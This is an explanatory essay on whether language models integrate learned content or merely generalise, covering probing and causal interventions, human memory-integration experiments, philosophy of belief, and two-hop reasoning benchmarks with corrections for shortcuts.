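# Integration and generalisation in language models: whether learned representations are put to use in new situations

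## Representations, training and new situations: the background

Large language models, which power assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, are neural networks that produce text one small piece at a time. They often correctly answer questions that nobody has asked before in quite the same form. Researchers disagree about how they do this. One possibility is integration, in which content that a model learned in one setting becomes available for other operations and can combine with other content. A model could also reach the same answers by cruder methods, and someone who sees only the answers may not be able to tell which method it used.

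### How a language model computes

Software first splits a text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. During training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. An optimisation procedure compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows, then slightly adjusts the model's weights to make that token more probable. The weights are the billions, or in some models trillions, of numbers that determine how the network turns an input into an output. Training repeats this process over an enormous body of text. Developers often continue it afterwards on a smaller set of chosen examples, which they call fine-tuning. Nobody writes facts or rules into the network by hand. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, note that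 people design the procedure by which a model learns but do not specify what it learns.

The weights normally stay fixed after training. For each input, the network computes new numbers, called activations, on the way to an output. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), a philosophical paper, contrasts these temporary states with the more permanent weights, which encode what the model has learned.

Most current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. For each token position in the text, a transformer keeps a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes it through a stack of layers. This running vector is called the residual stream. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of the inner workings of Claude models, describes it as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to. At the first layer, the vector holds little more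 than the identity of the current token. At the last layer, the model multiplies it by a fixed matrix to score every token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine the prediction.

A layer has two parts. Attention moves information from one token position to another. The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, then works on each position separately, and Barez and colleagues report that it often does the retrieving of facts. Both parts add their output to the stream without replacing what was there. If h is the stream as it enters a layer, and one leaves out some rescaling, then

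h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

and h″ goes on to the next layer. At any depth, therefore, the stream is the sum of the original token vector and everything that the layers have written so far. This has two practical consequences. Researchers can remove or alter one contribution and let the rest of the computation run on. And something that an early layer wrote may still sit in the stream many layers later even if no later layer reads it.

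### What it means to call a pattern a representation

A representation, in the loosest sense, is a pattern in a model's weights or activations that carries information about something. One thing carries information about another, as smoke does about fire, if knowing the first reduces uncertainty about the second. The standard measure is mutual information, I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X) is the entropy of X, roughly how unpredictable it is, and H(X|Y) is the entropy that remains given Y.

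Almost any state inside a network passes this test for some feature. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, therefore sets a stricter test, with four conditions that together suffice for an internal state to represent a feature. The state must carry information about the feature, and the system must be able to exploit that information. Exploiting it must enable robust behaviour, meaning behaviour that survives small changes in circumstances. The state must also play a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Yetman gives the example of a street map of Toronto, which carries information about the streets but also about the type of ink the printer had in stock. A driver uses only the information about the streets, so for that driver the map represents only the streets.

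It can be unclear what a pattern represents. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) takes up a problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, in which an activation occurs when a network is shown a dog, and also when it is shown a horse in bad light. The activation could represent dogs and occasionally be mistaken, or it could represent dogs-or-badly-lit-horses and never be mistaken. Correlation alone can't determine which is right. One influential family of answers appeals to what the activation is for, which again means looking at how the rest of the system uses it.

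Barez and colleagues likewise build causal relevance into their definition of a "feature", the unit that researchers look for in activations. That is awkward when the question is whether representations are used, so it seems clearer to let "representation" mean only that a pattern carries information, and to state separately whether the pattern has an effect. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) call a representation deployable for a given context if it plays a causal role in the response to that context, and inert if it does not. It is flexibly deployable if it plays such a role in contexts other than the one that gave rise to it.

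### Reading information out, and testing whether the model uses it

The most common tool for finding representations is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read some property off a model's activations. To test whether the first layer of a translation model carries information about the language of its input, for example, they run many English and French sentences through the model, record the activations at that layer, label each record with the right language and train the probe on the pairs. The model stays unchanged. In the simplest case the probe computes g(Wh + b), where h is the activation vector, W and b are numbers that the probe learns, and g turns the result into a prediction. If the probe does well on sentences outside its training set, the language is decodable from that layer.

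Information that a probe can decode from a model may have no effect on the model's output. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a minimal case, illustrated here with invented numbers. A model must choose between two answers, 0 and 1, each correct half the time. Its score for answer 0 is always 5. Its score for answer 1 is 2 when 1 is correct and 1 when it is not. The model gives the answer with the higher score, so it always answers 0 and is right half the time. A probe with access to both scores can be right every time by checking whether the score for answer 1 is 2 or 1. The entropy of the correct answer is one bit. Seeing the scores reduces it to zero, but seeing only the model's answer leaves it at one bit.

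If we now change the second score from 1 to 2 and leave everything else alone, the model still answers 0. This is a causal intervention, in which we change an internal state and check whether the output changes as predicted. Here it shows that the answer does not depend on the information the probe found. The size of the change matters. Raising the second score to 6 does flip the answer, but the model never produces a 6 on its own, so the flip would show how the network reacts to a value it never produces and very little about how it uses the values it does produce.

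A probe can also be accurate without detecting the property it was trained to find. Yetman discusses experiments by Levinstein and Herrmann, who trained probes to separate true from false statements using the activations of the language model LLaMA. The probes were right between 72 and 97 per cent of the time. On negated versions of the same statements their accuracy fell sharply, in some cases to below chance, so they had probably found something that merely correlated with truth in the original statements. A powerful probe may also compute the property itself from information that the model never combines. A common safeguard is to train the same kind of probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real task. But no refinement of this sort removes what Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, calls the disconnect between the probe and the original model, because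 the probe is a separate system and its success is primarily a fact about that system.

Researchers intervene on real models in several ways. They can remove a piece of information and see whether the model gets worse at the task. If a probe uses the direction w in activation space, replacing the activation h with h − (h·w / ‖w‖²)w deletes the part of h that lies along w. In activation patching, they copy an activation from a run on one input into a run on a different input and check whether the second run's output moves towards the first's. In steering, they add a vector to the stream to push the output in some direction.

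None of these is conclusive alone. A model may hold the same information in two places, so that deleting one copy changes nothing. Yetman compares this to a house set on fire by a grease pan and a lightning strike at once, where preventing only one would not have saved the house. A change in output can also mislead, because an intervention may disturb several features together or work through a pathway that the model does not ordinarily use. Still, if an edit changes the output in just the way we would expect if the representation had the supposed content, that is much better evidence that the model uses the representation than any probe score.

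The best-known example of the full procedure is Othello-GPT, a small transformer introduced in *Emergent World Representations* (2022). It was trained on move sequences from the board game Othello, without the rules or a picture of the board, and learned to produce legal moves 99.99 per cent of the time. When the researchers retrained it on data that left out a quarter of the game tree and tested it on games from the whole tree, its moves were legal 99.98 per cent of the time, which Yetman takes as strong evidence against simple memorisation. Only a nonlinear probe could recover the board position well from the activations. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this left open whether the probe, rather than the model, had computed the position.

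Nanda and colleagues later found that a linear probe can read the board if it sorts the squares into "mine", "yours" and "empty" instead of black, white and empty. They then added a vector to the residual stream to flip one piece from "yours" to "mine" in the model's representation, and the predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. So the model uses its representation of the board at least some of the time. Late in a game, when nearly every empty square is a legal move, it often arrives at a move before it has computed the position, so whether the representation matters evidently depends on the situation.

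Work on other systems suggests that what a probe can read from a model often differs widely from what the model uses. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split a model's activations into many small features during a task about truthful and deceptive answers. Deleting features that mattered to both the probe and the model flipped the model's output substantially more often than deleting an equal number that mattered only to the probe. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found mismatches in both directions in image models that count objects. Probes could read the count from final-layer activations, but patching those activations had no effect on the answer. Patching certain middle-layer activations did flip the answer, even though probes recovered little from them, so a weak probe result is poor evidence that a part of the network is idle.

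### Learning in context and learning in weights

A model can have information in its weights, from training, and in its context, from the prompt. Models also learn new tasks from a few examples or a description in the prompt, without any change to the weights. This is called in-context learning.

Barez and colleagues describe one mechanism for in-context learning. Given the sequence A B C A B, a model can predict C even if those symbols never appeared together in its training data. In a two-layer transformer without MLPs, an attention head in the first layer writes information about the preceding token into each position. At the second B, a head in the next layer attends to the position marked as following an earlier B, which holds C, and raises C's score. The model thus applies a procedure stored in its weights to a fact given in the prompt. Whether a model acquires such procedures depends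 partly on its training data. In experiments by Chan and colleagues on artificial sequences, in-context learning emerged only when items came in bursts and many classes were rare. When the same content was spread evenly, the models stored it in their weights instead.

It also matters whether the model writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) gives the example of asking who won the Nobel Prize for literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. With a chain of thought, a model writes that she was born in 1989 and then that the 1989 laureate was Camilo José Cela. Every token the model writes becomes part of its input, so after the first step the year is in context and the model only has to recall who won that year. If the user demands an immediate answer, the model presumably must find the year in its earlier layers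 so that later layers can use it to find the name.

Evans calls the second case out-of-context reasoning, in which the model reaches a conclusion that requires non-trivial reasoning, but the reasoning does not appear in the preceding text. It may happen as the input passes through the layers, or partly during training. The term goes back to *Taken out of context* (2023). In an example from that work, which *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) retells, researchers fine-tuned a model on descriptions of a fictional chatbot, Pangolin, that speaks German. When they later prompted the model as Pangolin, it replied in German, although the prompt did not mention the language. The model did poorly on the tests until the fine-tuning data included paraphrases of the descriptions. In *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues instead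 emphasise that the premises appear only in training, never in the task prompt. In the strictest cases, neither the facts nor the reasoning steps appear in the prompt or the output. Even then, as Evans concedes, researchers often cannot be sure that the model reasoned rather than remembered the answer, so they look for questions whose answers it is unlikely to have memorised.

### What a success on something new leaves open

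The simplest alternative to reasoning is a look-up table, a stored list of inputs and their outputs. A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 has no entry for 13 × 12, so a model that handles truly new inputs must be doing more than exact look-up. Its success doesn't show how it handles them, however. Yetman imagines a driver, Maha, who knows one route home by heart and gets a call asking her to collect the children from school on the way. She arrives home with the children. Perhaps she had a map, on her phone or in her head. But she might have tried every street until she found the school, or followed a habit of turning right that happens to lead there from anywhere in the neighbourhood. The outcome is the same in each case, and we could tell the cases apart only by blocking a road, moving her to another city or looking at what she was consulting.

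The same question arises for language models when one succeeds at something new: how did it use what it had learned? One answer is that it drew on representations that many tasks share and that therefore carry over to a new one. Another is that it relied on many separate mechanisms, each of which works for a limited range of inputs, but which together cover far more inputs than any one of them. A third view is that no single answer fits a whole model, because what it can do with a piece of information depends on whether that information is in its weights, in its prompt or in reasoning it has already written out.

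## How integration differs from generalisation

A model generalises when it performs correctly on inputs outside its training data, whatever mechanism produces the answers. Any such claim is relative to that data. Machine-learning researchers speak of a training distribution, meaning the range of inputs from which the training examples came and how often each kind occurs in it. They usually set some examples aside, train the model on the rest and score it on the held-out ones. A harder test draws its inputs from a different distribution, with longer sentences, say, or with facts in combinations that never occurred in training. Either way the score has the form

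A(f) = P[f(x) = y(x)], with x drawn from T

where f(x) is the model's answer to input x, y(x) is the correct answer and T is the distribution of test inputs. Nothing in the formula refers to how the model computes f. Two models that give the same answers throughout T get the same score, however different they are inside.

Integration concerns how a model holds content, and whether what it learned in one setting is available to other operations and can combine with other content. The word has no settled meaning in machine learning, where researchers also use the partly overlapping terms composition, transfer, reasoning and flexible use. This definition is therefore a choice, borrowed from older literatures on human memory and the nature of belief.

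### How people link separate memories

Suppose you meet a colleague in the park with her daughter, and you remember seeing the girl there last week with a man. You will probably infer that the man and your colleague are connected, although you have never seen them together. Liu, Johansson and colleagues (2024) use this example in *The effects of episodic context on memory integration* to introduce a standard laboratory task. Participants learn a pair of items, A-B, and later a second pair, B-C. The researchers then ask which item goes with A, and the right answer is C. Participants have never seen A and C together, so a right answer goes beyond what they were shown.

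Psychologists have two main explanations for how people connect A with C. On the integrative encoding account, seeing B with C brings A back to mind, and the person stores one joined memory of all three. On the flexible retrieval account, the person stores A-B and B-C separately and puts them together only when a question requires it. Both count as integration under the definition above, because in both cases what the person learned about B and C becomes available for a question about A. Psychologists sometimes reserve "integrated" for the joined memory and sometimes use "memory integration" for both. A language model could likewise link two facts during training or only while answering.

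Banino, Koster and colleagues (2016), in *Retrieval-Based Model Accounts for Striking Profile of Episodic Memory and Generalization*, tried to tell the two accounts apart by adding a second question to the test. In their first experiment, 24 people studied pictures of objects, shown in pairs. The objects formed 80 triplets, studied in five rounds of 16, and each pair appeared once, for two and a half seconds. At the test, participants saw one object and chose its partner from two others. The wrong option was a familiar object from another triplet, so participants could not choose by familiarity alone. After each choice, they were asked the second question, which was whether the two objects had appeared together ("direct") or were connected only through a third ("indirect").

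If A, B and C merge into one memory, people should remember less well which objects appeared together, and better inference should go with worse memory for the pairs. If the memories stay separate and people draw on them to infer, those who remember the pairs well should also infer well. Guessing would give 50 per cent on either question. The average results were as follows.

| | A-B | B-C | A-C |
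|---|---|---|---|
| Correct choice of partner | 93% | 89% | 83% |
| Correct "direct" or "indirect" answer | 83% | 57% | 69% |
| Time taken to choose | 2.80 s | 3.55 s | 4.70 s |

People usually knew that C belonged with A but could barely say whether they had seen B and C together, which seems to favour the joined memory. But a regression analysis found that better memory for the A-B and B-C pairs went with better inference about A and C, as the retrieval account predicts. The slow A-C choices also suggest that people were still working out the answer at the test. The link between memory and inference appeared again in a second experiment, in which the researchers told 21 people to keep the pairs apart and did not warn them of an inference test. A-C accuracy there was only 66 per cent.

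Banino and colleagues then built small neural networks to see which design would reproduce the results. In their retrieval model, REMERGE, the pairs A-B and B-C each have their own unit, and activity can loop between these units and the units for single objects. Presenting A activates the A-B unit, which activates B, which activates the B-C unit and so C. The rival networks had a unit for the whole triplet and no loop. The simplest rival fitted the data badly. The most complex, which also had units for the separate pairs, fitted reasonably well, but REMERGE fitted better with one fewer parameter.

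REMERGE also offers an explanation for the poor B-C judgements. The researchers assumed that learning A-B first slightly weakens the learning of B-C. When the network then receives B and C, some activity spreads to A, which is not on the screen, and this mismatch pushes the network towards answering "indirect". So a person can lose track of which things occurred together without having merged them in memory. The study doesn't rule out merged memories, because Banino and colleagues tested only some models of that kind. They accept that both mechanisms may operate.

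More recent work suggests that the brain both integrates related events and keeps them separate. In *Episodic events are flexibly encoded in both integrated and separated neural representations* (Liu, Johansson and Bramão, 2026), 36 people watched short films made with the video game The Sims 4 while scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity (EEG). In one film character A met character B, and in a later one B met a new character, C. The researchers compared brain activity during each A-B film with activity during the matching B-C film, moment by moment, using non-matching films as a baseline. Activity patterns in the matching films were more similar than in the baseline at several moments while C was on the screen, and less similar when B appeared.

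Greater similarity 2.8 seconds into the B-C film was associated with correct inferences about A and C. Greater dissimilarity when B appeared was associated with correct answers about which characters had actually met. Liu and colleagues conclude that the brain forms both joined and separate memories of the same events, for different uses. However, the differences in similarity were small, and the evidence is correlational. It has the same weakness as a probe result in a language model, since nobody altered the patterns to see whether the answers would change. Both studies do show that accuracy on A-C questions alone could not have established whether memories were integrated, so the researchers also had to measure something else.

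### Beliefs and states that only resemble them

Philosophers reached a similar idea by asking what makes a mental state a belief. Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, contrasts beliefs with what he calls subdoxastic states, which help to produce beliefs but are not beliefs themselves. A fluent speaker of English can tell at once whether a new sentence is grammatical, but usually cannot state the rule involved. Stich supposes, for the sake of argument, that the speaker's mind stores this rule, r, and that the speaker comes to believe that if r is correct, the linguist Noam Chomsky is seriously mistaken. A linguist who believes both r and this conditional will conclude that Chomsky is mistaken. The ordinary speaker will not draw that conclusion, although his mind also stores r and uses it whenever he hears a sentence.

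Stich calls beliefs "inferentially promiscuous" because almost any belief can help to produce almost any other, given suitable other beliefs. The stored rule helps only with a few tasks, such as understanding speech and judging sentences. Stich gives a second example from vision. Julesz showed people two identical patterns of random dots, one to each eye, and then shifted a patch of one pattern sideways. The patch seemed to float in front of or behind the other dots. Some state in the visual system presumably registers the size of the shift, but it leads to little except impressions of depth. Someone who believes the shift is that size, perhaps from measuring it, can use the belief as a premise for conclusions about almost anything.

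Stich's other mark of belief is access to consciousness. The definition of integration leaves this out, because one can ask whether content is available for many uses without asking whether anybody is aware of it. His grammar case is still relevant, since speakers generalise to an enormous range of new sentences from content that is largely cut off from everything else they know. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* lists the same isolation among three differences that Martin Davies drew in 1989 between tacit and ordinary knowledge. It also raises the prior question of whether the speaker stores the rule at all, since a cyclist rounding a corner moves as certain equations of physics describe but need not know them.

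Integration is different from inference. Gilbert Harman argued that perception involves inference all the way from the stimulation of the retina, and that whatever serves as data for an inference counts as a belief. Stich largely accepts the first claim but rejects the second. A specialised system can make inferences internally and still pass on only a few kinds of result. Similarly, a language model may compute an answer in several steps without making the intermediate results available for any other task.

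*Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* replies to this line of thought that the states people can put into words are less sophisticated than they seem, while those they can't put into words are more sophisticated than they seem. It concludes that both kinds meet standards of integration imperfectly and are equally good candidates for belief. This would be a serious problem for a definition of belief, but it is less of a problem for a notion of integration that allows for degrees, as Stich's phrase "comparatively limited range" of inferences already does. It also means that nobody should hold a language model to a standard of complete integration, since people don't meet that standard either.

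The philosopher Gareth Evans proposed a related requirement, the generality constraint, in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). Under this constraint, someone who can think that a is F must also be able to think that a is G and that b is F, for other properties and things she has an idea of. If she can think that the kettle is hot and that the suitcase is heavy, she should be able to think that the kettle is heavy. If she can't, it is doubtful that her thought about the kettle has separate parts for the kettle and for being hot. Philosophers dispute how far the requirement extends. *The generality of particular thought* raises objections to two arguments for Evans's strong version and gives a new argument for a weaker one.

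Stich's criterion is about what a whole belief can lead to, while Evans's is about whether its parts can recombine. The definition of integration draws on both. Neither criterion requires the resulting thoughts to be true, so a person who can think that the kettle is heavy satisfies Evans's criterion even if the kettle is light.

### Several things that go by the name

Someone who says that a language model integrates information may mean any of several things. The illustrations below are invented.

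| What "integration" may mean | Illustration | What a failure would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Binding the features of one object | In a story with a red cube and a blue ball, red belongs to the cube | The model describes a blue cube |
| Combining facts | Ana lives in Lyon and Lyon is in France, so Ana lives in France | The model states both facts but cannot name Ana's country |
| Sharing content across formats | A price learned from a table helps to answer a question in prose | The model gives the price only when it completes a table |
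| Making content available to new tasks | Street directions learned for navigation help to estimate distances | The model gives good directions and useless distances |
| Drawing on one skill in another | Arithmetic helps to adapt a recipe for ten guests | The model does the sums when asked but gets the recipe's quantities wrong |

A model could succeed at one of these and fail at another. A model needs binding to describe almost any scene, and binding implies very little about wider use. Combining facts is closer to the definition, but a model might do it for only one type of question. A model that fails to share content across formats learns the same content separately for each one, which is called compartmentalisation. Use in new tasks fits the definition best, and it is what Lepori, Linzen and colleagues have in mind when they distinguish deployable representations from inert ones. The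 worry with skills is that a model may have a skill only within the tasks where it learned it.

Because of these differences, a result about binding, for example, does not show that a model can apply what it knows to an unfamiliar task.

### Three models with the same score

An invented example shows why a score on held-out questions can't reveal which of the possible mechanisms a model used. A training text states which town each of 1,000 fictional people lives in and which country each of the 40 towns is in. For 800 of the people, it also includes the question of which country they live in, with the answer. The same question about the other 200 people forms the held-out test. Three models each answer all 200 questions correctly.

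The first model, Joined, stores a person's country in its weights as it learns the person's town, and retrieves the country when asked. Stepwise stores only the town. When asked, it looks up the town and then the town's country. Surname answers from the ending of the person's surname without using the town, which works because each ending happens to occur in only one country in this fictional world.

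To identify Surname, we can test the models on people whose surnames don't indicate where they live. We teach all three models the names and towns, but not the countries, of 50 new people who have moved abroad. Joined and Stepwise answer correctly for all 50. Surname is wrong every time, because it gives the country that the surname suggests.

Joined and Stepwise still have identical scores. To tell them apart, we change a fact that many answers depend on. The town of Orlen now belongs to a different country. We train both models further on this fact, but on nothing about the people who live in Orlen. Stepwise then gives the new country for every resident. Joined still gives the old one, because it stored a separate answer for each resident and the further training changed none of those answers.

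| | 200 held-out people | 50 people who moved abroad | Residents of Orlen after the border change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joined | Correct | Correct | Old country |
| Stepwise | Correct | Correct | New country |
| Surname | Correct | Wrong | Old country |

Joined and Stepwise resemble the two accounts of human memory. Both combine facts, but at different times, and a model that combines them in advance has to revise every stored conclusion when a premise changes. Stepwise may not be fully integrated, though, because its two-step look-up might work only for questions that ask which country somebody lives in. It might fail if asked whether two people live in the same country, despite having every fact it needs. A real model might also use all three methods for different people, and a single label for the whole model would then be misleading.

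### Integrated and wrong

Surname and Stich's ordinary speaker both generalise with little or no integration of the relevant content. Integration can also occur without successful generalisation, most simply when a premise is false. Suppose a woman believes that a shop closes at eight and knows that the walk takes twenty minutes. She sets off at half past seven and finds that the shop closed at seven. She combined her belief about the closing time with her knowledge of the walk and applied both to a new decision. Her only mistake was about the closing time. Because integration can start from a false premise, false facts are useful for testing it in language models. A model that draws the consequences of a false fact is less likely to have simply remembered them.

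In human memory, linking related episodes can itself produce false memories. Bowman, de Araujo Sanchez and colleagues (2021), in *Generalization and False Memory in an Acquired Equivalence Paradigm*, give the example of two friends from New York, Kyle and Brad. Kyle says that he is spending the summer at the Jersey Shore, and you assume that Brad will too. Later you may remember Brad telling you so, though you only inferred it. They cite experiments by Carpenter and Schacter in which people who made inferences across related episodes tended to attribute details of one episode to the other. *Examining memory specificity and generalization contributions to false recall in DRM paradigm* describes a similar pattern, in which the false memories appeared only after people had taken an inference test, and only for the inferences they got right. The same act of linking therefore seems to have produced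 both the correct inference and the false memory.

Bowman and colleagues examined how regularly integration and generalisation occur together. Participants learned from feedback where each of eight people lived and where four of them went on holiday. Each person was paired with someone who lived in the same city, and the training left out the holiday destination of one person in each pair. When participants later guessed that this person went to the same place as their partner, the researchers counted it as generalisation. This sense of the word is looser than in machine learning, since the training supplied no fact about that person's holiday for the guess to match. In the first experiment, participants then had to say when, if ever, they had seen the person together with the two destinations on offer. This combination had appeared only in the test after training, so participants who said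 they had seen it during training had a false memory of its source.

The researchers also varied how much the two faces in a pair resembled each other by blending photographs. Across three experiments, greater resemblance led to more generalisation, but high rates of generalisation did not always come with high rates of false memory, so linking episodes can lead to error but does not have to. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that the false reports are hard to interpret, because a participant may have thought of the connection during training and later misremembered it as something shown on the screen.

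### Is integration only wider generalisation?

A sceptic could say that integration is just generalisation to more kinds of input. Each test that separated the three models consisted of more questions with right and wrong answers. Surname generalised to people with typical surnames but not to people who had moved. Calling Stepwise more integrated would then only describe its wider range of success, without explaining it.

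The sceptic is right that much of the evidence for integration is success on more varied inputs. But a model could succeed on them either by using one store of facts for everything or by having separate mechanisms for people who have moved, for border changes and for comparing two people, each learned from its own examples. We would expect a model with separate mechanisms to do worse on the next kind of question, for which it had no mechanism. The sceptic can answer that this is still a prediction about inputs, even if nobody has tried those inputs yet.

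The border change is harder to explain away. Accuracy is a property of f, the function that a model computes while its weights stay fixed. Before the border moved, Joined and Stepwise could in principle have computed the same f, and so generalised equally well over any range of inputs. Yet the same lesson changed them in different ways. They differed in how f responds when one piece of stored content changes, which even a complete list of the values of f would not show. Interventions inside a model can reveal the same kind of difference. If we replace the representation of the town while Stepwise is working, its answer changes to match, whereas Surname uses no representation of the town.

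False memories are another problem for the sceptic, because they show that integration can't simply be a measure of success. Someone who links two episodes and then misremembers who said what may have integrated more than someone who kept the episodes apart, and got fewer answers right because of it.

The objection is still useful because it shows that a claim of integration is empty unless it implies something about what the model would do on a new input, after being taught something new, or under an intervention on its internal states. It also explains why outsiders have difficulty testing such a claim when a company doesn't let them retrain the model or examine its activations. They have only the model's answers, so they can use new questions to rule out cruder mechanisms one at a time, but they can't be sure they have thought of them all.

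## What a test of integration has to show

Claims that a model integrates two facts usually start from a correct answer. Take an invented novel, *The Ninth Ferry*, by Ilse Maro, who was born in Norway. "In which country was the author of *The Ninth Ferry* born?" is a two-hop question because answering it requires two facts joined by a middle term, Maro, which the question doesn't mention. Suppose a model answers "Norway" without writing out any reasoning. Six findings would let us conclude from that answer that the model integrates what it knows about Maro.

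| Finding | What a positive result permits | What a negative result permits |
|---|---|---|
| The model knows each fact by itself | We can't blame a wrong answer on a missing fact | The question does not test combination in this model |
| The combination is new to the model | The model did not simply recall the whole answer | A right answer may be a memory, though a wrong one still counts against the model |
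| No shortcut leads to the answer | Combining the facts becomes the best explanation of success | Some of the successes, perhaps all, may involve no combination |
| A representation of Maro is present while the model answers | The model has what it needs for the second fact, but may not use it | The probe may have missed it, or the model may have stored "*The Ninth Ferry*, Norway" as one fact |
| Changing that representation changes the answer as predicted | The model uses the representation for this question | The model may do without it, or may hold a second copy |
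| The same representation serves a different operation | The content is available beyond its first use, which is integration as defined here | The content may be tied to one use, or the model may be unable to do the second task at all |

### Known facts in a new combination

It is easy to check whether a model knows the separate facts, and the check matters because a missing fact would otherwise look like a failure to combine them. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained models on controlled text about individuals. The models still failed to combine facts when they answered 97 per cent of single-fact questions correctly. At that level, missing facts could explain failures on at most about 6 per cent of two-fact questions.

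Novelty is harder to establish, partly because it can mean several things. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, classify generalisation experiments by the kind of difference, or shift, between training and test data. They write the distribution of inputs x and answers y as

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x)

In a covariate shift, p(x) changes and p(y | x) does not, so the inputs are new but the rule for answering them is the same. In a label shift, the same input calls for a different answer. For example, "It doesn't run" is a complaint in a software review but not in a mascara review. In a full shift, both p(x) and p(y | x) change. A two-hop test is normally meant to be a covariate shift, because the question about Maro is new but the steps from a novel to a country are the same as before.

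A researcher also has to state what separates the test data from the training data. For the Maro question, it could be that no training text mentions both the novel and Norway, or, more strictly, that no two-hop training question involves Maro. The same model could count as generalising under the first definition and as failing under the second. Karmim and colleagues tried nine ways of adding examples of combination to the training data. The training carried over to unseen questions about people who had appeared in such examples, but never to questions about people who had not. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, set the stricter condition, with test questions whose middle term appears in no two-hop training example. They tested a standard transformer and two existing designs that pass their activations through the same layers more than once, and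 each answered almost none of the questions.

Companies rarely publish their training data in full, so outsiders can rarely check whether either definition is met. Hupkes and colleagues use the term "assumed shift" for experiments that assume, without checking, that the training and test data differ, sometimes because the researchers have no access to the data.

One way to rule out answers remembered from the original training is to invent the facts. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, made up 693 pairs of facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They fine-tuned models on all the single facts. They also trained the models on two-hop questions, which require combining both facts, for 450 pairs to teach them the task, then tested them on the two-hop questions for the other 243. But facts added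 by fine-tuning may behave differently from facts learned in the original training. Without written reasoning, the models were at chance when both facts were invented, yet often succeeded when one was a real fact they already knew.

Another remedy is to join real facts that nobody is likely to have joined before. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* asks, for example, which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death. Memorisation is then unlikely but still possible, and it becomes more likely once the questions are public, because later models may train on them, a problem called contamination. For this reason, *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, recommends keeping some questions private. It cites GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems, on which models scored markedly higher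 than on newly written problems of the same kind.

### Shortcuts around the middle term

A model may answer a new question using a cue that is merely associated with the right country, as the invented model Surname did. For instance, the title *The Ninth Ferry* might occur mostly in texts about Norway. Balesni and colleagues report earlier findings that memorised answers account for much, but not all, of models' success on two-hop questions about the real world.

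Careful question design can rule out some shortcuts. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* uses question types with so many possible answers that always giving the most common one would score below 5 per cent. It also avoids descriptions that work almost as names, such as "the 17th US president" for Andrew Johnson, because a question about that president's birthday effectively has only one hop. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) removes chains with a direct link between entities that should be connected only through others. In tests with the facts in the prompt, it also adds invented names and 16 decoy chains.

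When the facts are in the prompt, researchers can also delete one and see whether the model still answers correctly. Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *REALHOP*, did this with several well-known benchmarks. For each question that a model answered correctly with the full text, they removed the evidence for one hop at a time and recorded how often the model then failed. If a question has two supporting passages and the model fails without the first but not without the second, the question scores one half. The Behavioral Necessity Rate is the average of these scores. As a control, they deleted background text of similar length.

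On the benchmark MuSiQue, three recent models averaged 87.4 per cent correct with the full text, 87.3 per cent after the control deletion and 65.4 per cent after one piece of evidence was removed. The necessity rate was 27.4 per cent, so most right answers stayed right without a fact they supposedly needed. On two other standard benchmarks the rate was about 17 per cent.

The low rate shows that a right answer on these benchmarks is weak evidence that a model followed the intended chain of steps. It does not prove that the models failed to combine facts. Without the passage about a novel's author, a model may still recall the author from training and combine that memory with the rest of the text.

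Tao and colleagues then rebuilt the MuSiQue questions with invented entities and added complete false trails. In one example, Evan Hale's son wrote *Winter Letters*, which is on display at Harbor Museum, and Hale's nephew wrote *Cedar Pages*, which is on display at West Museum. A question about the son's manuscript now depends on the family relationship, because both manuscripts are in museums. The necessity rate rose to 94.4 per cent, and the models still answered between 68.5 and 83.5 per cent of the questions correctly. Both numbers matter because a model that simply named one of the museums in the text would also fail once the passage about the right one was removed, but it could not reach that accuracy if the text mentioned several museums.

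### Correcting a score for shortcuts

If some shortcuts remain, we can estimate how much they contribute. Suppose a researcher writes 200 questions like the one about Maro and keeps the 150 for which the model correctly answers a separate question about each of the two facts. The model answers 60 of the 150 correctly, or 40 per cent. As a control, she gives it only the title of each novel and asks which country it associates with the book. It names the right country 18 times, or 12 per cent.

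Let c be the share of questions on which the model combines the facts, s the share that the shortcut would get right, and p the share of right answers. If the model is right whenever it combines the facts, and otherwise only when the shortcut happens to work, then

p = c + (1 − c)s

c = (p − s) / (1 − s) = (0.40 − 0.12) / (1 − 0.12) ≈ 0.32

The corrected rate is about 32 per cent, or 48 of the 150 questions.

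The formula assumes that the shortcut works equally often whether or not the model combines the facts. That may well be false, because a question about a famous novel is probably easier to answer both by the shortcut and by combining the facts. The true rate would be 40 per cent if the model also combined the facts in all 18 questions that the shortcut gets right, and 28 per cent (42 out of 150) if it did so in none of them.

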